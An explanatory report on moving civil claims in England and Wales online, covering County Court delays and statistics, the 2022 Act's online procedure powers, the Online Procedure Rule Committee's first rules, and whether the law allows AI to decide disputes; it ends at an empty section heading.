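# Digital civil justice reform in England and Wales and proposals for AI-made decisions

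## How civil disputes are decided in England and Wales

England and Wales, which share a single legal system, are moving civil claims from paper to online services. Civil claims are disputes over matters such as unpaid debts, injuries and homes, in which one side asks a court to order the other to pay or to do something. In 2022 Parliament created a committee to write rules for the online services, and the first rules took effect on 7 September 2026. Over the same years Sir Geoffrey Vos, then the most senior civil judge, suggested that artificial intelligence could decide some civil disputes itself. In October 2026 the judiciary took the more cautious official position that AI may support judges' decisions but not replace them. Moving procedure online and letting AI decide disputes are separate changes to a system in which judges already decide only a small share of claims.

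### Courts, tribunals and who runs them

Most civil cases go to the County Court, a single court that sits in towns and cities across both countries. It usually deals with debt, repossession, personal injury, the return of goods and insolvency, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Civil courts* (2025). The High Court takes the cases that are particularly important, complex or large. In the House of Commons Justice Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), Vos told MPs that cases range from a High Court trial that may last three months and concern billions of pounds to a ten-minute County Court hearing about possession of someone's home.

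Specialist tribunals sit alongside the courts. They hear, for example, appeals about welfare benefits and immigration, and claims by workers against employers. Their queues are growing fast. Between July 2025 and July 2026, the open employment caseload rose from 50,495 to 79,336, and open benefit and child support appeals rose from 81,014 to 133,373, according to monthly data from His Majesty's Courts and Tribunals Service (HMCTS, 2026).

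The Lady Chief Justice heads the whole judiciary. Under her, the Master of the Rolls is head of civil justice and presides over the civil side of the Court of Appeal. Vos held the post from January 2021, and Sir Colin Birss, previously his deputy in civil justice, succeeded him on 1 November 2026. The Lord Chancellor is the cabinet minister in charge of the Ministry of Justice, which sets policy on the courts and funds them. HMCTS is the agency that employs the court staff, maintains the buildings and builds the online services. The Lord Chancellor and the Lady Chief Justice oversee it in partnership under a 2014 framework document, but Vos told the MPs that senior judges do not run it. A Master of the Rolls who wants a digital court can therefore press for one and help write its rules, but depends on HMCTS for the software and on ministers for the budget.

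Judges have much more control over procedure. The Civil Procedure Rules (CPR) govern most civil cases, and a committee of judges, lawyers and lay members makes them under the Civil Procedure Act 1997. The Master of the Rolls chairs that committee and the newer one for online proceedings. The committee submits its rules to the Lord Chancellor, who can allow or disallow them. The government then lays them before Parliament, where either House can annul them. Practice directions supplement the rules with detailed instructions. The Master of the Rolls makes the civil ones with power delegated by the Lady Chief Justice, and the Lord Chancellor or a junior minister approves them. Parliament does not vote on practice directions, so they are convenient for trying out new procedures.

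### The path of a small claim

Suppose a builder says a customer owes £2,000. The builder completes a claim form, on paper or online, and pays a fee. The customer receives a copy with a response pack and has 14 days to reply. She can pay, admit the debt and ask for more time, or dispute all or part of it. If she does not reply in time, the builder can ask for default judgment, which is judgment for the claimant without a ruling on who was right.

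If she files a defence, the case first goes to a court officer, who is a member of staff rather than a judge. Under Part 26 of *The Civil Procedure Rules 1998*, the officer provisionally assigns it to one of four "tracks", the procedural routes for cases of different size and difficulty. The small claims track is the normal one for claims worth up to £10,000. The limits are lower for injury claims, where compensation for the injury itself must normally be no more than £5,000 after a road accident or £1,500 after most other accidents. The officer then sends both sides a questionnaire about how the case should run, and they have at least 14 days to return it. In a County Court money claim, a party who doesn't return it gets a further notice allowing seven days. If the party still doesn't respond, the court strikes out their claim or defence "without further order", so even someone who has filed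 a defence can lose before any judge has read the papers.

The next step is mediation, which is now compulsory for most small money claims. A mediator employed by HMCTS tries to help the parties settle, usually by telephone, but cannot impose an outcome. In July 2026, HMCTS recorded 10,001 small claims mediations, of which 2,663 (about 27%) ended in settlement.

The builder and the customer reach a judge only if all this fails. A judge confirms the track and gives directions, which are orders about evidence and dates. A district judge, who handles routine County Court cases, then holds a fairly informal hearing where both may speak for themselves. The judge decides whose account to believe, applies the law and gives reasons, often on the spot. The loser may ask for permission to appeal.

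### How many claims reach a judge, and how long they take

Annual totals for 2025 come from the Ministry of Justice's *Civil Justice Statistics Quarterly* (2026). Legal Futures' *Record number of claims lodged at the county court* (2026) and the Law Gazette reported the ministry's figures for April to June 2026.

| County Court | 2025 | April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claims issued | 1,938,000 | 571,250 |
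| Claims defended | 279,000 (14%) | 82,000 (14%) |
| Trials, including small claims hearings | 54,000 (3%) | 12,000 (2%) |
| Median wait from issue to trial, small claims | 36.1 weeks (October–December) | 41 weeks |
| Median wait, larger claims | 57.4 weeks (October–December) | 55.9 weeks |

The percentages are shares of claims issued in the same period. They are approximate, because a trial usually concerns a claim issued the year before. About one claim in seven is defended, and two or three in a hundred reach trial.

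Few civil claims reach a judge, most commonly because the defendant never responds. The courts issued 368,000 judgments between April and June 2026, of which about 346,000 (94%) were default judgments, or six for every ten new claims. Vos told the MPs that some 90% of civil claims settle before they reach a judge, but these figures show that this cannot be true of all claims.

The 571,250 claims were the most in any quarter since the ministry began this series in 2009. About 245,000 were for less than £500, and the ministry thought claims over parking on private land had probably caused the rise. So the growth is mostly in small debts that companies pursue in bulk. This may also explain some of the shorter waits in late 2025, which the Law Gazette suggested might be partly due to fewer complicated cases and more simple money claims.

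### What MPs found in 2025

The House of Commons Justice Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, spent more than a year examining the County Court. Its scathing report, *Work of the County Court* (2025), came out on 21 July 2025. The passages reproduced in Civil Litigation Brief's *The House of Commons Justice Committee* (2025) describe unacceptable delays, asbestos and rats in the buildings, and a "patchwork" of paper and digital systems.

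Much of the trouble involved the Civil National Business Centre in Northampton, which issues almost all money claims. Between April 2024 and March 2025 it received more than 865,000 telephone calls. Only 60% got through, after an average wait of over 24 minutes. A Ministry of Justice official told the committee that 80% of the centre's emails came from people asking for updates on their cases, so the backlog produced more emails, which added to it.

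HMCTS tried to fix this with a £1 billion reform programme, launched in 2016, that was supposed to make County Court cases digital from beginning to end. As the committee's chair, Andy Slaughter, told the Commons in Hansard's *Work of the County Court* (2025), the agency extended the timetable four times and repeatedly scaled back the plan. When the programme closed in March 2025, 23% of cases were fully digital. Vos told the committee that nearly every case was held partly on paper, partly on a new system and partly on CaseMan, an old database that could not exchange information with the new system. Frustrated staff had created another set of records by scanning files into PDFs. The new system had no way to upload letters, so a judge preparing for trial had to ring the office to ask whether the parties had already settled.

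Vos thought the general picture of a failing court "not entirely fair". He said the worst problems were at Northampton, at the Central London court, and in the shortage of salaried district judges across London and the south-east. The committee's evidence partly supports him, since four-fifths of the slowest courts were in London and the south-east. But delays at Northampton hold up money claims from everywhere, so it is odd to treat them as a local difficulty.

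The MPs called for a comprehensive review of the court. They wanted HMCTS to design future digital reforms with users and introduce the reforms only after extensive trials had proved them reliable. Legal Futures reported in *MPs demand complete overhaul of "dysfunctional" county courts* that the MPs also asked the ministry to consult on using AI in the County Court and to report its conclusions by the end of 2026. In its October 2025 response, the government accepted 17 recommendations but rejected the call for a review.

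The mean wait for small claims has since fallen from the committee's figure of over 50 weeks to 48.5 weeks in April to June 2026, still around nine weeks longer than at the end of 2019. The 41 weeks in the table is a median. Long-running cases pull the mean upwards, so comparing the table's figure with the committee's would overstate the improvement.

### Litigants in person and AI-drafted claims

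A litigant in person is a party without a lawyer. They are common in the County Court, and Slaughter told the Commons that successive cuts to legal aid had increased their number. In the last quarter of 2025, both sides had a lawyer in 39% of defended claims. In another 41%, only the claimant had one, as is usual when a company sues an individual.

Many of these people now turn to a chatbot. Vos said in a speech in February 2026 that their "first port of call is ChatGPT or Copilot". Local Government Lawyer's *Courts must prepare for a surge in AI-generated claims* reported that he expected the tools to sharply increase the number and complexity of claims, because anyone can now describe a grievance, upload a pile of documents and get back an arguable case for free.

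The record number of claims in 2026 does not confirm that prediction, because parking companies chasing small debts are unlike the litigants Vos had in mind. Defended claims, which rose 15% over the year to April–June 2026, might be a better place to look for people using chatbots, but the ministry's quarterly figures show whether parties had lawyers, not whether they used AI. For now, the evidence on volume comes from what judges report.

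*Birss eyes page limit for litigants in person to state their case* (Rose, 2026) mentions a litigant in person who filed a 300-page skeleton argument, a document meant to be a short written outline of a party's case. A month before he became Master of the Rolls, Birss proposed a limit of perhaps five pages for explaining a case, with no limit on attached supporting documents. He pointed out that the Supreme Court and the Court of Appeal already have page limits, while the lower courts generally have none.

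Birss saw benefits in the practice. He said judges often found that AI helped litigants in person explain themselves more clearly and make more relevant points, and that many of these people "would never see a real lawyer" anyway. He also worried that fluent AI drafting could hide a litigant's lack of mental capacity, which a judge might otherwise notice. His remarks suggest that AI makes some cases easier for judges to follow but adds hours of reading to others, because litigants can produce long documents with little effort.

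### Online paperwork, fixed rules and AI judgments

People discussing "digital justice" tend to treat three different things as one. The first is putting paperwork online, which changes how documents reach the court. The builder in the example above files a web form instead of posting a paper one, but the same district judge hears the same evidence.

Fixed-rule automation is software that applies a rule somebody wrote in advance. It would be well suited to the sanction for ignoring the court's questionnaire, which depends on whether the reply arrived within the seven days. The same facts always produce the same result, and anyone who has the rule can check it.

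An AI-produced judgment is different because no rule written beforehand settles what the AI model should conclude. If a builder says a customer agreed to extra work and the customer denies it, the model would have to weigh the two accounts, choose between them, apply the law and write the reasons.

Evidence about one of these is often weak evidence about another. The reform programme's record is a good reason to doubt that HMCTS can deliver software on time, but it has little bearing on whether a model could judge the builder's claim well. Vos has cited the 60 million disputes a year that eBay resolves online. These show that people will use a quick online process when the sums are small, but not whether the same people would accept an AI model's finding that they were lying.

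The more useful division is by who decides. A **machine-made decision** resolves a dispute and takes effect without a human judge having decided it. It need not involve AI, since fixed-rule software can produce one too. A **machine-assisted decision** is one that a human judge makes after using AI output to reach it or write it. Birss has said that he and some other judges ask AI to check their judgments for internal inconsistencies, a mild form of assistance that he finds useful and "quite annoying". A judge who signed an AI's draft after barely reading it would also formally be making a machine-assisted decision, though the losing party might struggle to distinguish it from a machine-made one.

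## The online court proposal of 2016 and the Judicial Review and Courts Act 2022

The online rules that took effect in September 2026 began as a plan for a separate online court. Richard Susskind, then the Lord Chief Justice's adviser on technology, and Lord Justice Briggs, a judge of the Court of Appeal, both wanted software to help people prepare and settle their claims, with human judges still making contested decisions. Parliament passed legislation on the third attempt, in 2022, but the Act creates a rule-making committee instead of a court. The committee's potential remit is far wider than the one Briggs proposed for the online court.

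### The 2015 report and the idea of a computer judge

In April 2014 the Civil Justice Council, an advisory body chaired by the Master of the Rolls, set up a group under Susskind to study online dispute resolution for civil claims under £25,000. Online dispute resolution means settling a disagreement mostly over the internet, with or without a human expert. In *Online Dispute Resolution for Low Value Civil Claims* (2015), the group complained that court technology projects often put new systems on top of old procedures and delivered "mess for less". It wanted HMCTS to start afresh with an internet-based court.

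Software in this court would first help people classify their grievance and learn their rights, free of charge. If that did not end the dispute, human facilitators would read the papers online and mediate, advise or encourage the parties to negotiate. Judges would decide any remaining disputes, mostly from documents, with telephone conferences where needed. Their decisions would be binding and open to appeal, like other court decisions. Judges could send a case to an ordinary courtroom if, for example, a witness's credibility was better judged in person.

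The group expected few disputes to reach a judge. Its model was the Financial Ombudsman Service, which handles complaints about financial firms and where staff below the ombudsmen dealt with 90% of the work. It also cited eBay, where an employee made a binding decision if a buyer and seller could not agree. The forecast now looks optimistic. HMCTS's mediators settle only about a quarter of their small claims, although Susskind's facilitators would have had more freedom to advise the parties.

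In 2015, Susskind's group also considered whether computers might one day act as judges. Its list of likely future technology included "systems that make decisions", and it predicted that AI would be widely used in online dispute resolution in the 2020s. AI would diagnose people's legal problems, draft their documents and help them negotiate without a human mediator. For judges, it would be an "intelligent assistant" that suggested possible decisions and lines of reasoning. The group did not expect AI to replace human judges, "at least for the purposes of this report", which left the possibility open.

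The same report concluded that an online process could satisfy Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which guarantees a fair hearing by an independent and impartial tribunal. This conclusion is sometimes useful to people who want more automation, but the reasoning behind it offers little support for an AI judge, because the group was considering judges who work online and thought an independent judiciary should be at the core of any public system for resolving disputes.

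### Briggs's online court

In July 2015 the Lord Chief Justice and the Master of the Rolls commissioned Briggs to review the structure of the civil courts. His final report, the Judiciary of England and Wales' *Civil Courts Structure Review* (2016), came out a year later. It proposed a new court that people could use with little help from lawyers, with its own user-friendly rules. The court would eventually be compulsory for the claims it covered.

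Briggs's argument was mainly about cost. Astin explains in *'Navigation without lawyers'* that Briggs thought legal fees and the risk of having to pay the other side's costs deterred people from bringing smaller claims. He set the ceiling for claims at £25,000 and suggested that the court might start at £10,000. He answered the complaint that this was second-class justice for unimportant claims by saying that £25,000 was at least a year's take-home pay for the average person. People with such claims could not hire lawyers at a sensible cost, or manage properly without them. He excluded possession claims, larger injury claims, professional negligence, intellectual property and many disputes about housing repairs, some of them only for the early years.

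Suppose the customer in the earlier example wants to sue her builder over bad work. She would answer the software's questions about whom the dispute is with, whether it concerns quality, price or delay, and whether there is a written contract, which she could upload. The software would turn her answers into a document that the builder and the court could follow, then take the builder through similar questions to produce his defence. It would also explain the basic law, but not advise her on her own facts. Astin thought success would depend on how well the software turned people's answers into an understandable claim and how much law they would have to apply themselves.

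At the second stage, a member of court staff called a case officer would handle routine case management, recommend a way to settle and perhaps run the mediation, which Briggs did not want to make compulsory. If the parties did not settle, a County Court judge would decide the case on the documents, by telephone, by video or at a hearing. Briggs treated the traditional trial as a last resort. A judge might, for example, hold a short hearing only on the point where the builder and the customer contradicted each other.

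Briggs first thought that some case officers would need no legal training, but he later proposed that they all be lawyers, called "case lawyers". HMCTS would employ them, and judges would train and supervise them. They could make procedural decisions and, as court staff already did, enter default judgments. They could not decide disputes about the parties' legal rights. Briggs thought that people came to court to have a judge apply the law to their dispute, and that a decision by someone else would be inadequate even with a right of appeal.

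Any party could ask a judge to reconsider a case officer's decision. Before his final report, Briggs had compared several forms of this right. He thought a limited review would be too weak, because the judge might step in only if the officer was clearly wrong, and an appeal too cumbersome, because officers would have to write detailed reasons for every small decision. He preferred that the judge take the decision again. The party would not need permission, but there would be a short time limit and a modest penalty for using the right to delay the case. This is generous to the litigant and works well for procedural decisions that a judge can redo in minutes. It would save much less of judges' time if an officer, or a machine, had decided a contested claim, because the judge would have to hear the whole case again. The legal advisers now in the County Court are a later version of the same idea.

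### The reform programme and the two lost bills

The Lord Chief Justice and the Master of the Rolls backed Briggs's review in January 2017, according to the New Law Journal's *Briggs’ review is endorsed* (2017). HMCTS was meanwhile building an online court as part of its reform programme. In a parliamentary briefing, *Courts and Tribunals (Online Procedure) Bill*, the legal charity LawWorks put the planned cost at £1.2 billion, while MPs later cited £1 billion. Susskind's group had hoped for a launch in 2017, and Briggs wanted the online court to take nearly all money claims up to £25,000 by 2020. Neither happened on time, and fewer than a quarter of County Court cases were fully digital when the programme closed in 2025.

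In 2016, Astin had seen a warning sign in the forms for the "accelerated" procedure, which lets landlords recover a home without a hearing. Without a hearing, the forms are a tenant's main protection, but almost a year after tenants gained new rights, the ministry had still not added them to the forms. A mistake like that in an online system would affect everyone who used it until somebody corrected the software.

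The government put the new online procedure into the Prisons and Courts Bill of February 2017, which fell because of the general election that June (Zander 2019, *Online justice*). A much smaller bill in 2018 revived some of the provisions on court staff but not the online procedure. According to the Legal Education Foundation, the 2017 bill had 38 clauses on courts and judges, while the 2018 bill had three substantive clauses. The 2018 bill became an Act that lets rule committees allow court staff to do work that judges traditionally did.

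The proposal returned in the Courts and Tribunals (Online Procedure) Bill, which the government introduced in the House of Lords on 1 May 2019. This time peers worried about the power it gave ministers. The Lords Constitution Committee warned, in UK Parliament's *Courts and Tribunals (Online Procedure) Bill* (2019), that a minister could move many or even all civil, family and tribunal cases online and so curtail oral hearings. Legal Futures' *Call for curbs on Lord Chancellor’s power over online rule committee* reports that Lord Faulks, a former justice minister, said nothing in the bill prevented a Lord Chancellor from having disputes "resolved by officials".

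The government partly gave way by agreeing that the Lord Chancellor would need the senior judges' consent, not just their advice, before choosing which cases went online. Lord Judge, a former Lord Chief Justice, thought this was not enough and won an amendment that also required judges' consent before a minister could order the committee to make particular rules. MPs then backed a government amendment to limit Lord Judge's change. The minister argued that his version would "fetter" the Lord Chancellor's power to carry out government policy (Legal Futures, *MPs restrict role of Lord Chief in setting online court rules*).

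The bill reached its Commons committee stage in late July 2019 and got no further before the parliamentary session ended that October, when unfinished bills normally lapse. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, Susskind had described the bill as the start of a project that would take "10, 15, 20 years in reality". The first online rules arrived seven years later, so his estimate was more realistic than the official timetables.

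### What online rules must and may require

The government tried again in 2021, and the *Judicial Review and Courts Act 2022* became law in April 2022. Sections 19 to 33 deal with online procedure, and most came into force on 28 June 2023. Solicitors Journal's *The times they are a'changing* called them "the biggest reform of English and Welsh civil procedure for 150 years". Their potential scope supports that description, but they change nothing for litigants until somebody makes rules under them.

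The Lord Chancellor first makes regulations that specify a kind of case, which can be almost any civil or family case or a case in most tribunals, including the employment tribunals. Section 20 lets the regulations define a kind of case by its value, among other things, but does not require a financial limit. There must then be Online Procedure Rules for each kind of case the regulations specify.

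Under section 19, the rules must require people to start the case, or at least some part of it, electronically. They may also require the parties to conduct the case and attend hearings electronically, and may require that the case itself be "disposed of by electronic means". The committee must use its powers with a view to four aims:

- practice and procedure that are accessible and fair
- rules that are simple and simply expressed
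- disputes that can end quickly and efficiently
- support for innovative methods of resolving disputes.

"With a view to" is fairly weak wording. It sets an aim for the committee, so a litigant who merely found a rule confusing would have trouble showing that the committee had broken the law.

The rules can also move cases between courts and let one court or tribunal hear related disputes together. This could help a tenant whose problem currently falls partly to a court and partly to a tribunal. But section 19 lets the rules send cases only to courts and tribunals that already exist in law. The committee can therefore change how existing courts and tribunals work, but it cannot create the separate court that Briggs wanted.

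Section 23 gives the committee the same general powers as the existing rule committees for each kind of case. The committee can adopt their rules, with or without changes, and can leave a subject to practice directions. Important details of an online process could therefore be set out in practice directions, which receive much less parliamentary scrutiny than the rules.

The committee's rules can also affect disputes that have not reached court. Section 24 covers online services that help people resolve a dispute without legal proceedings. The rules may allow such a service to pass its information to the court, and may let a judge take into account what a party did or failed to do there. They can limit this to services that are on an approved list or have a certificate. Lord Falconer, a former Lord Chancellor, understood that Vos wanted people to use these services before or during the online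 court process. He asked who would check their quality, since private providers could come to play a significant part in civil justice. Quality would matter if, for example, an AI service proposed a settlement and the customer ignored it. The service could not impose the settlement on her, but a rule might let the judge hold her silence against her.

### The committee and the ministers

The committee has six members under section 22. The Lord Chief Justice appoints three judges and may choose one of them as chair. The Lord Chancellor appoints one lawyer, one person who knows the advice sector and one person with experience of how people use online portals. Birss thought the mixture of law and technology was important, and said in Legal Futures' *Online rule committee will be catalyst for digital justice, says Birss* (2022) that the committee would prevent coders from effectively governing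 digital justice.

JUSTICE, a law reform and human rights charity, thought six members were too few. Its *Judicial Review and Courts Bill Online Procedure* (2022) noted that the Civil Procedure Rule Committee had 17. JUSTICE also wanted a seat for the court staff who would make procedural decisions under the new rules. The committee's small size concentrates power. Rules need three members' signatures if one of them is the chair, and four otherwise. The three judges can therefore make rules without the Lord Chancellor's appointees if one of the judges is the chair, but the appointees always need the support of at least one judge.

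The Lord Chancellor has other powers to influence procedure. The Act gives senior judges a veto over some of these powers but not others. The Lord Chief Justice holds the veto for courts, and the Senior President of Tribunals holds it for tribunals.

| Lord Chancellor's power | Senior judges' role | Parliament's role |
|---|---|---|
| Specify which cases the online rules cover (s. 20) | Must agree | Must approve |
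| Give parties a choice of rules, or take cases out of the online rules (s. 21) | Must agree | Must approve |
| Change the committee's membership (s. 25) | Must agree | Can annul |
| Allow or disallow the committee's rules (s. 26) | None | Can annul rules once allowed |
| Require rules that achieve a stated purpose (s. 27) | None | Can annul the resulting rules |
| Amend other legislation to make way for online rules (s. 28) | Must be consulted | Must approve changes to Acts; can annul others |

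JUSTICE wanted the judges to have a veto over the powers in sections 27 and 28 too, as Lord Judge had argued in 2019. It feared that the Lord Chancellor could otherwise override rules that the judges had accepted. The danger under section 27 seems smaller than the briefing suggests, because a minister can state the purpose but the committee makes only such rules "as it considers necessary" to achieve it. Section 28 is more worrying, because it lets a minister change an Act of Parliament after merely consulting the judges. Both Houses would have to approve the change, but they can normally only accept or reject such regulations, not amend them.

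### Paper and help for people who struggle online

The 2019 bill, as the government introduced it, would have allowed online-only cases with no paper alternative. The 2022 Act improves on this. Under section 19(6), rules that require a person without a lawyer to start or conduct a case electronically must also let that person choose another way. Parties with lawyers have no such right. The protection is weaker for electronic hearings, because a court may order that someone take part in another way but does not have to.

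Section 29 also requires the Lord Chancellor to arrange support for people who need help with online procedure. This was roughly what the Constitution Committee had asked for in 2019. But the Lord Chancellor decides what support is "appropriate and proportionate", and section 33 limits it to people who have "difficulties in accessing or using electronic equipment".

JUSTICE objected that this definition was too narrow. A person who uses a phone every day may still be unable to follow a legal process because of poor English, a learning disability or the stress of a divorce. The definition also left unclear whether someone who owned a phone but could not afford data would qualify. JUSTICE backed a new clause that would have guaranteed local face-to-face help, translation and yearly independent evaluations, but the Act does not contain it.

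Estimates of how many people need help vary with what the researchers counted. Susskind's group noted in 2015 that 22% of the British population did not use the internet, but argued that most of them knew someone who could help, leaving about 5% without such help. JUSTICE cited a 2017 study in which 15% of people in the UK did not use the internet and another 14% used it only in a limited way. These figures describe the general population rather than people who go to court, and someone who owns a phone may still be unable to write a defence on it. A forum on litigants in person suggested to Briggs in December 2015 that well over half of those then using the courts might struggle with computers. That estimate was informal and is now old, but it did concern court users.

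### Pannick's objections and the government's reply

Lord Pannick, a barrister and independent peer, criticised section 19 in the Lords in February 2022. In the debate, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *96 Lord Pannick debates involving the Ministry of Justice*, he said the rules could abolish oral hearings in every civil case in the Court of Appeal. Lord Wolfson, the justice minister, pointed to the paper option in section 19(6), but Pannick replied that it protected only people without lawyers. He accepted that online hearings were sometimes convenient, but objected that the new rules could provide for "no hearings at all", leaving the parties to argue entirely in writing.

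Wolfson answered that a committee largely independent of government would make the rules, and that "ultimate control rests with the judiciary". As examples of judges already using technology sensibly, he cited the Commercial Court, where short applications were online by default, and family judges, who dealt online with arrangements that parents had already agreed. He thought it inconceivable that, in normal times, a court would remove a child from its parents in an online hearing, but he said this was for the judges to decide. His answer addressed the danger of a minister acting alone to abolish hearings, but not Pannick's point that the committee itself would have the legal power to do so.

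Pannick also wanted a financial limit. In 2019 the government had told peers that it intended to use the online procedure only for money claims up to £25,000, the ceiling Briggs had proposed. However, an official memorandum at the time called the limit only an "initial intention" and said the government wanted to be able to widen the scope later. Pannick asked whether the limit was still the plan. The government's safeguard against unwelcome extensions was parliamentary approval. Section 20 provides for this and for the judges' veto, but the Act contains no £25,000 limit.

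### Whether the Act allows a machine-made decision

Pannick and Wolfson were arguing about hearings, and both seem to have assumed that a judge would decide the case. Pannick imagined the press of a button replacing the oral hearing in an appeal, but he still expected a judge to decide the appeal. Sections 19 to 33 of the 2022 Act do not require a judge to decide every case, so the meaning of "disposed of by electronic means" matters.

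On the narrower reading, the phrase concerns only the medium. The surrounding words deal with starting cases and attending hearings electronically, so "disposed of" would naturally mean that a judge decides on electronic papers and sends out the judgment electronically. The history supports this reading, since Briggs reserved contested decisions for judges, and so does human rights law. The Constitution Committee argued in 2019 that courts would not interpret the bill's general words as unlimited authority to take away a fair hearing. A court could apply the same reasoning to the right to an independent and impartial tribunal, and refuse to read a phrase about electronic means as permission for an AI judge.

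The wider reading relies on section 19(8). It allows rules under which "the final determination of proceedings" happens electronically "as a result of steps which the parties take, or fail to take". This wording covers the outcome as well as the medium, because it describes a result that follows from what the parties do online, and it does not mention a judge. The committee must also aim to support innovative methods of resolving disputes, and section 19's list of things the rules may not do does not include deciding a case without a judge.

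Section 19(8) makes the narrow reading hard to accept in full. The rules could apparently let software enter default judgment against the builder's customer if she misses an online deadline, or judgment for the agreed sum if she clicks a button to admit the debt. Both would be machine-made decisions, though fixed-rule software could make them without AI.

An AI judgment on a contested claim is much harder to fit into those words. A supporter could argue that uploading evidence is a "step" and the AI model's judgment is its result, but that result would depend on how the model assessed each side's evidence, whereas the consequence of a missed deadline follows automatically. The same Act created an automatic online conviction procedure for some minor criminal offences and set out detailed provisions for it. It would be surprising if Parliament had authorised AI to decide disputed civil claims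 in a general phrase that nobody defending the bill explained that way.

The wording does not fully settle the matter, and the courts have had little chance to interpret it because the first online rules took effect only in September 2026. The committee could probably automate default judgments and agreed outcomes under the existing Act. A government that wanted AI to decide between the builder's account and the customer's should ask Parliament for a clear new power rather than rely on section 19.

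## The Online Procedure Rule Committee's rules, possession service and planned AI code

The Online Procedure Rule Committee (OPRC), which the 2022 Act created, has used little of its power so far. It first met in June 2023 with Vos as chair, and its first rules took effect more than three years later. They apply only to claims by social landlords to recover a home, and only in the areas of four County Court centres. Software sets the date of the first hearing in these cases, but a judge decides whether the tenant has to leave. The committee's interest in AI mostly concerns the advice and settlement services that people use before they go to court, and it plans to set standards for those services in a voluntary code.

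### Which cases the committee can make rules for

The Lord Chancellor gave the committee its first types of case on 29 April 2025. *The Online Procedure Rules (Specified Proceedings) Regulations 2025* cover property disputes in the civil courts and tribunals, and financial remedies (orders about money and property after a divorce) in the family courts.

The committee started with property. Its work on financial remedies had paused by its January 2026 meeting, when it asked Lord Justice Baker to find out what family rules would involve. Officials reported at that meeting that the courts minister had approved work on an extension to money claims, damages claims and employment tribunals. The Online Procedure Rule Committee's *Minutes of meeting on 19 January 2026* record that officials expected the new regulations to take effect in August 2026 if Parliament approved them in time. Money claims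 make up most of the County Court's work, so the extension would bring far more people under the online rules than the 2025 regulations did.

A month later the committee asked the drafters for broad wording. Its *Minutes of meeting on 16 February 2026* record that members wanted the regulations to cover every kind of employment claim. They also wanted to include all claims on HMCTS's two online platforms for money and damages, because those platforms might later take other kinds of case. If the final regulations used that wording, HMCTS could widen the committee's remit by adding a new type of claim to a platform, possibly without a vote in Parliament.

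It is unclear whether the extension has become law. The committee's minutes for April and June 2026 do not mention the regulations. Its *Statement on future priorities and next steps* (2026), published on 30 July, just before the August target, promised procedural rules only for possession. Even if Parliament has since approved the regulations, money and employment claims will stay under their existing rules until the committee writes new ones.

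### The Online Procedure Rules and their objective

The committee published a draft of its first rules on 4 December 2025, in *The Online Procedure (Core Rules and Pilot Schemes) Rules 2026 consultation*. Vos promised they would be "far more simple and accessible" than the CPR, as the Law Society Gazette's *Online dispute resolution comes a step closer with draft procedure rules* (2025) reported. The legal publisher LexisNexis counted 28 responses, which generally supported rules based on principles but raised concerns about digital inclusion and how the new rules would fit with existing ones.

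The committee signed the final version on 17 June 2026, and it came into force on 7 September. Two parliamentary committees examined it and neither raised a concern, according to UK Parliament's *Online Procedure (Rules and Practice Directions) Rules 2026*. One of them examined it two days after it took effect.

The December draft had three parts: principles, rules for every kind of online case, and a part for rules about particular kinds of case. For possession, the third part only referred to a practice direction, so most of the working detail is outside the rules. The committee described this arrangement as temporary. It wants to test the procedure first and move the detail into the rules once every landlord and tenant can use the service.

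Like the CPR, the rules begin with an "overriding objective", a statement of purpose that guides how judges apply the other rules. The CPR's objective is to deal with cases "justly and at proportionate cost". The new rules' objective is to resolve disputes quickly, efficiently, fairly and at proportionate cost, according to *Online Procedure Rules 2026*, a guide for landlords by the law firm Forbes Solicitors.

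An earlier draft of the objective referred to disputes being "resolved by digital means". In April 2026 the committee considered comments on this rule from the Senior President of Tribunals, Sir James Dingemans, and changed the phrase to "resolved using digital means". According to the committee's *Minutes of meeting on 27 April 2026*, members wanted "to avoid suggesting that disputes are resolved by technology rather than by judges".

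The minutes are good evidence of what the committee intended, and they fit the narrower reading of the Act's phrase "disposed of by electronic means". But they are a weak legal safeguard. The new phrase does not mention judges, so a later committee could automate default judgments without changing it. A court interpreting the rules would start with their text and might give the minutes little weight. The committee could add a separate rule guaranteeing every litigant a judge.

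Lawyers seem to have read the rules as the committee hoped. In Gatehouse Chambers' *Change is coming to an (online) County Court (probably) not near you* (2026), the barrister Adam Smith-Roberts noted that an online system might decide a case without a hearing. He did not find this very radical, because default judgments and the accelerated possession procedure already allow it for unopposed claims. He assumed that people would always be able to reach a judge if they needed one.

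### Duties, powers and the paper route

Parties must help the court achieve the overriding objective, cooperate with its management of the case, identify the real issues early and look for a settlement where appropriate. They must also act in good faith at all times, which Forbes thinks goes further than the CPR.

HMCTS must also provide guidance in plain English, adjustments for vulnerable users, help with the technology and alternatives for people who cannot use it. If the digital system fails, no party should be worse off. This last principle may be the most useful to a tenant, because she can cite it when asking a judge to excuse a deadline she missed during an outage.

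These duties were difficult to draft. The Law Society, which represents solicitors, had argued that the rules must "specify who is responsible for the obligations they create", Today's Family Lawyer reported. In February 2026 the committee was still discussing how far, if at all, its rules should bind HMCTS, and HMCTS asked to meet the drafters to make sure the rules did not conflict with its other legal responsibilities. The HMCTS duties listed in Forbes's guide suggest that the rules largely do what the Law Society asked, but a duty to provide guidance or support will achieve little if HMCTS lacks the staff to carry it out.

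Judges have wide powers to manage online cases, and authorised court staff share some of them. The court can shorten deadlines, or extend them even after they have passed. It can move a hearing, hold it remotely, encourage the parties to settle and decide whether a step is worth its cost. It can also dismiss an issue or a whole claim without a full hearing "where appropriate". Briggs wanted staff to take procedural decisions but never to rule on people's rights. Extending a deadline is clearly procedural, but dismissing a claim may amount to ruling on someone's rights, so it matters which of these powers staff have.

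People without lawyers can use paper forms, ask the court to upload their documents and receive updates by post. Rule 12 requires online proceedings to be "usable by all", and rule 19 lets people supply information by other means if they cannot use the digital service. At the April meeting Sarah Stephens, a committee member, asked whether rule 12 went far enough. Another member, Gerard Boyers, was unsure how it fitted with rule 19. Vos thought the wording clear and robust, and said the two rules should be read together. The committee wanted HMCTS to keep improving the digital service so that people who found it difficult would not normally use paper instead.

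The paper route has to match the online one, or people who use paper will be at a disadvantage. Officials told the committee that the existing paper forms gave less guidance and collected less information than the new online screens, according to the *OPRC November 2025 minutes*. They recommended new forms that followed the online questions, which would also make it easier for staff to enter the answers into the system.

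A court can also take a case out of the online system and let it continue under the traditional rules. Forbes calls this an important safeguard. But it requires a court order, so a party with a lawyer can only ask to leave the online system, not insist on it.

### A rent arrears claim in Bradford

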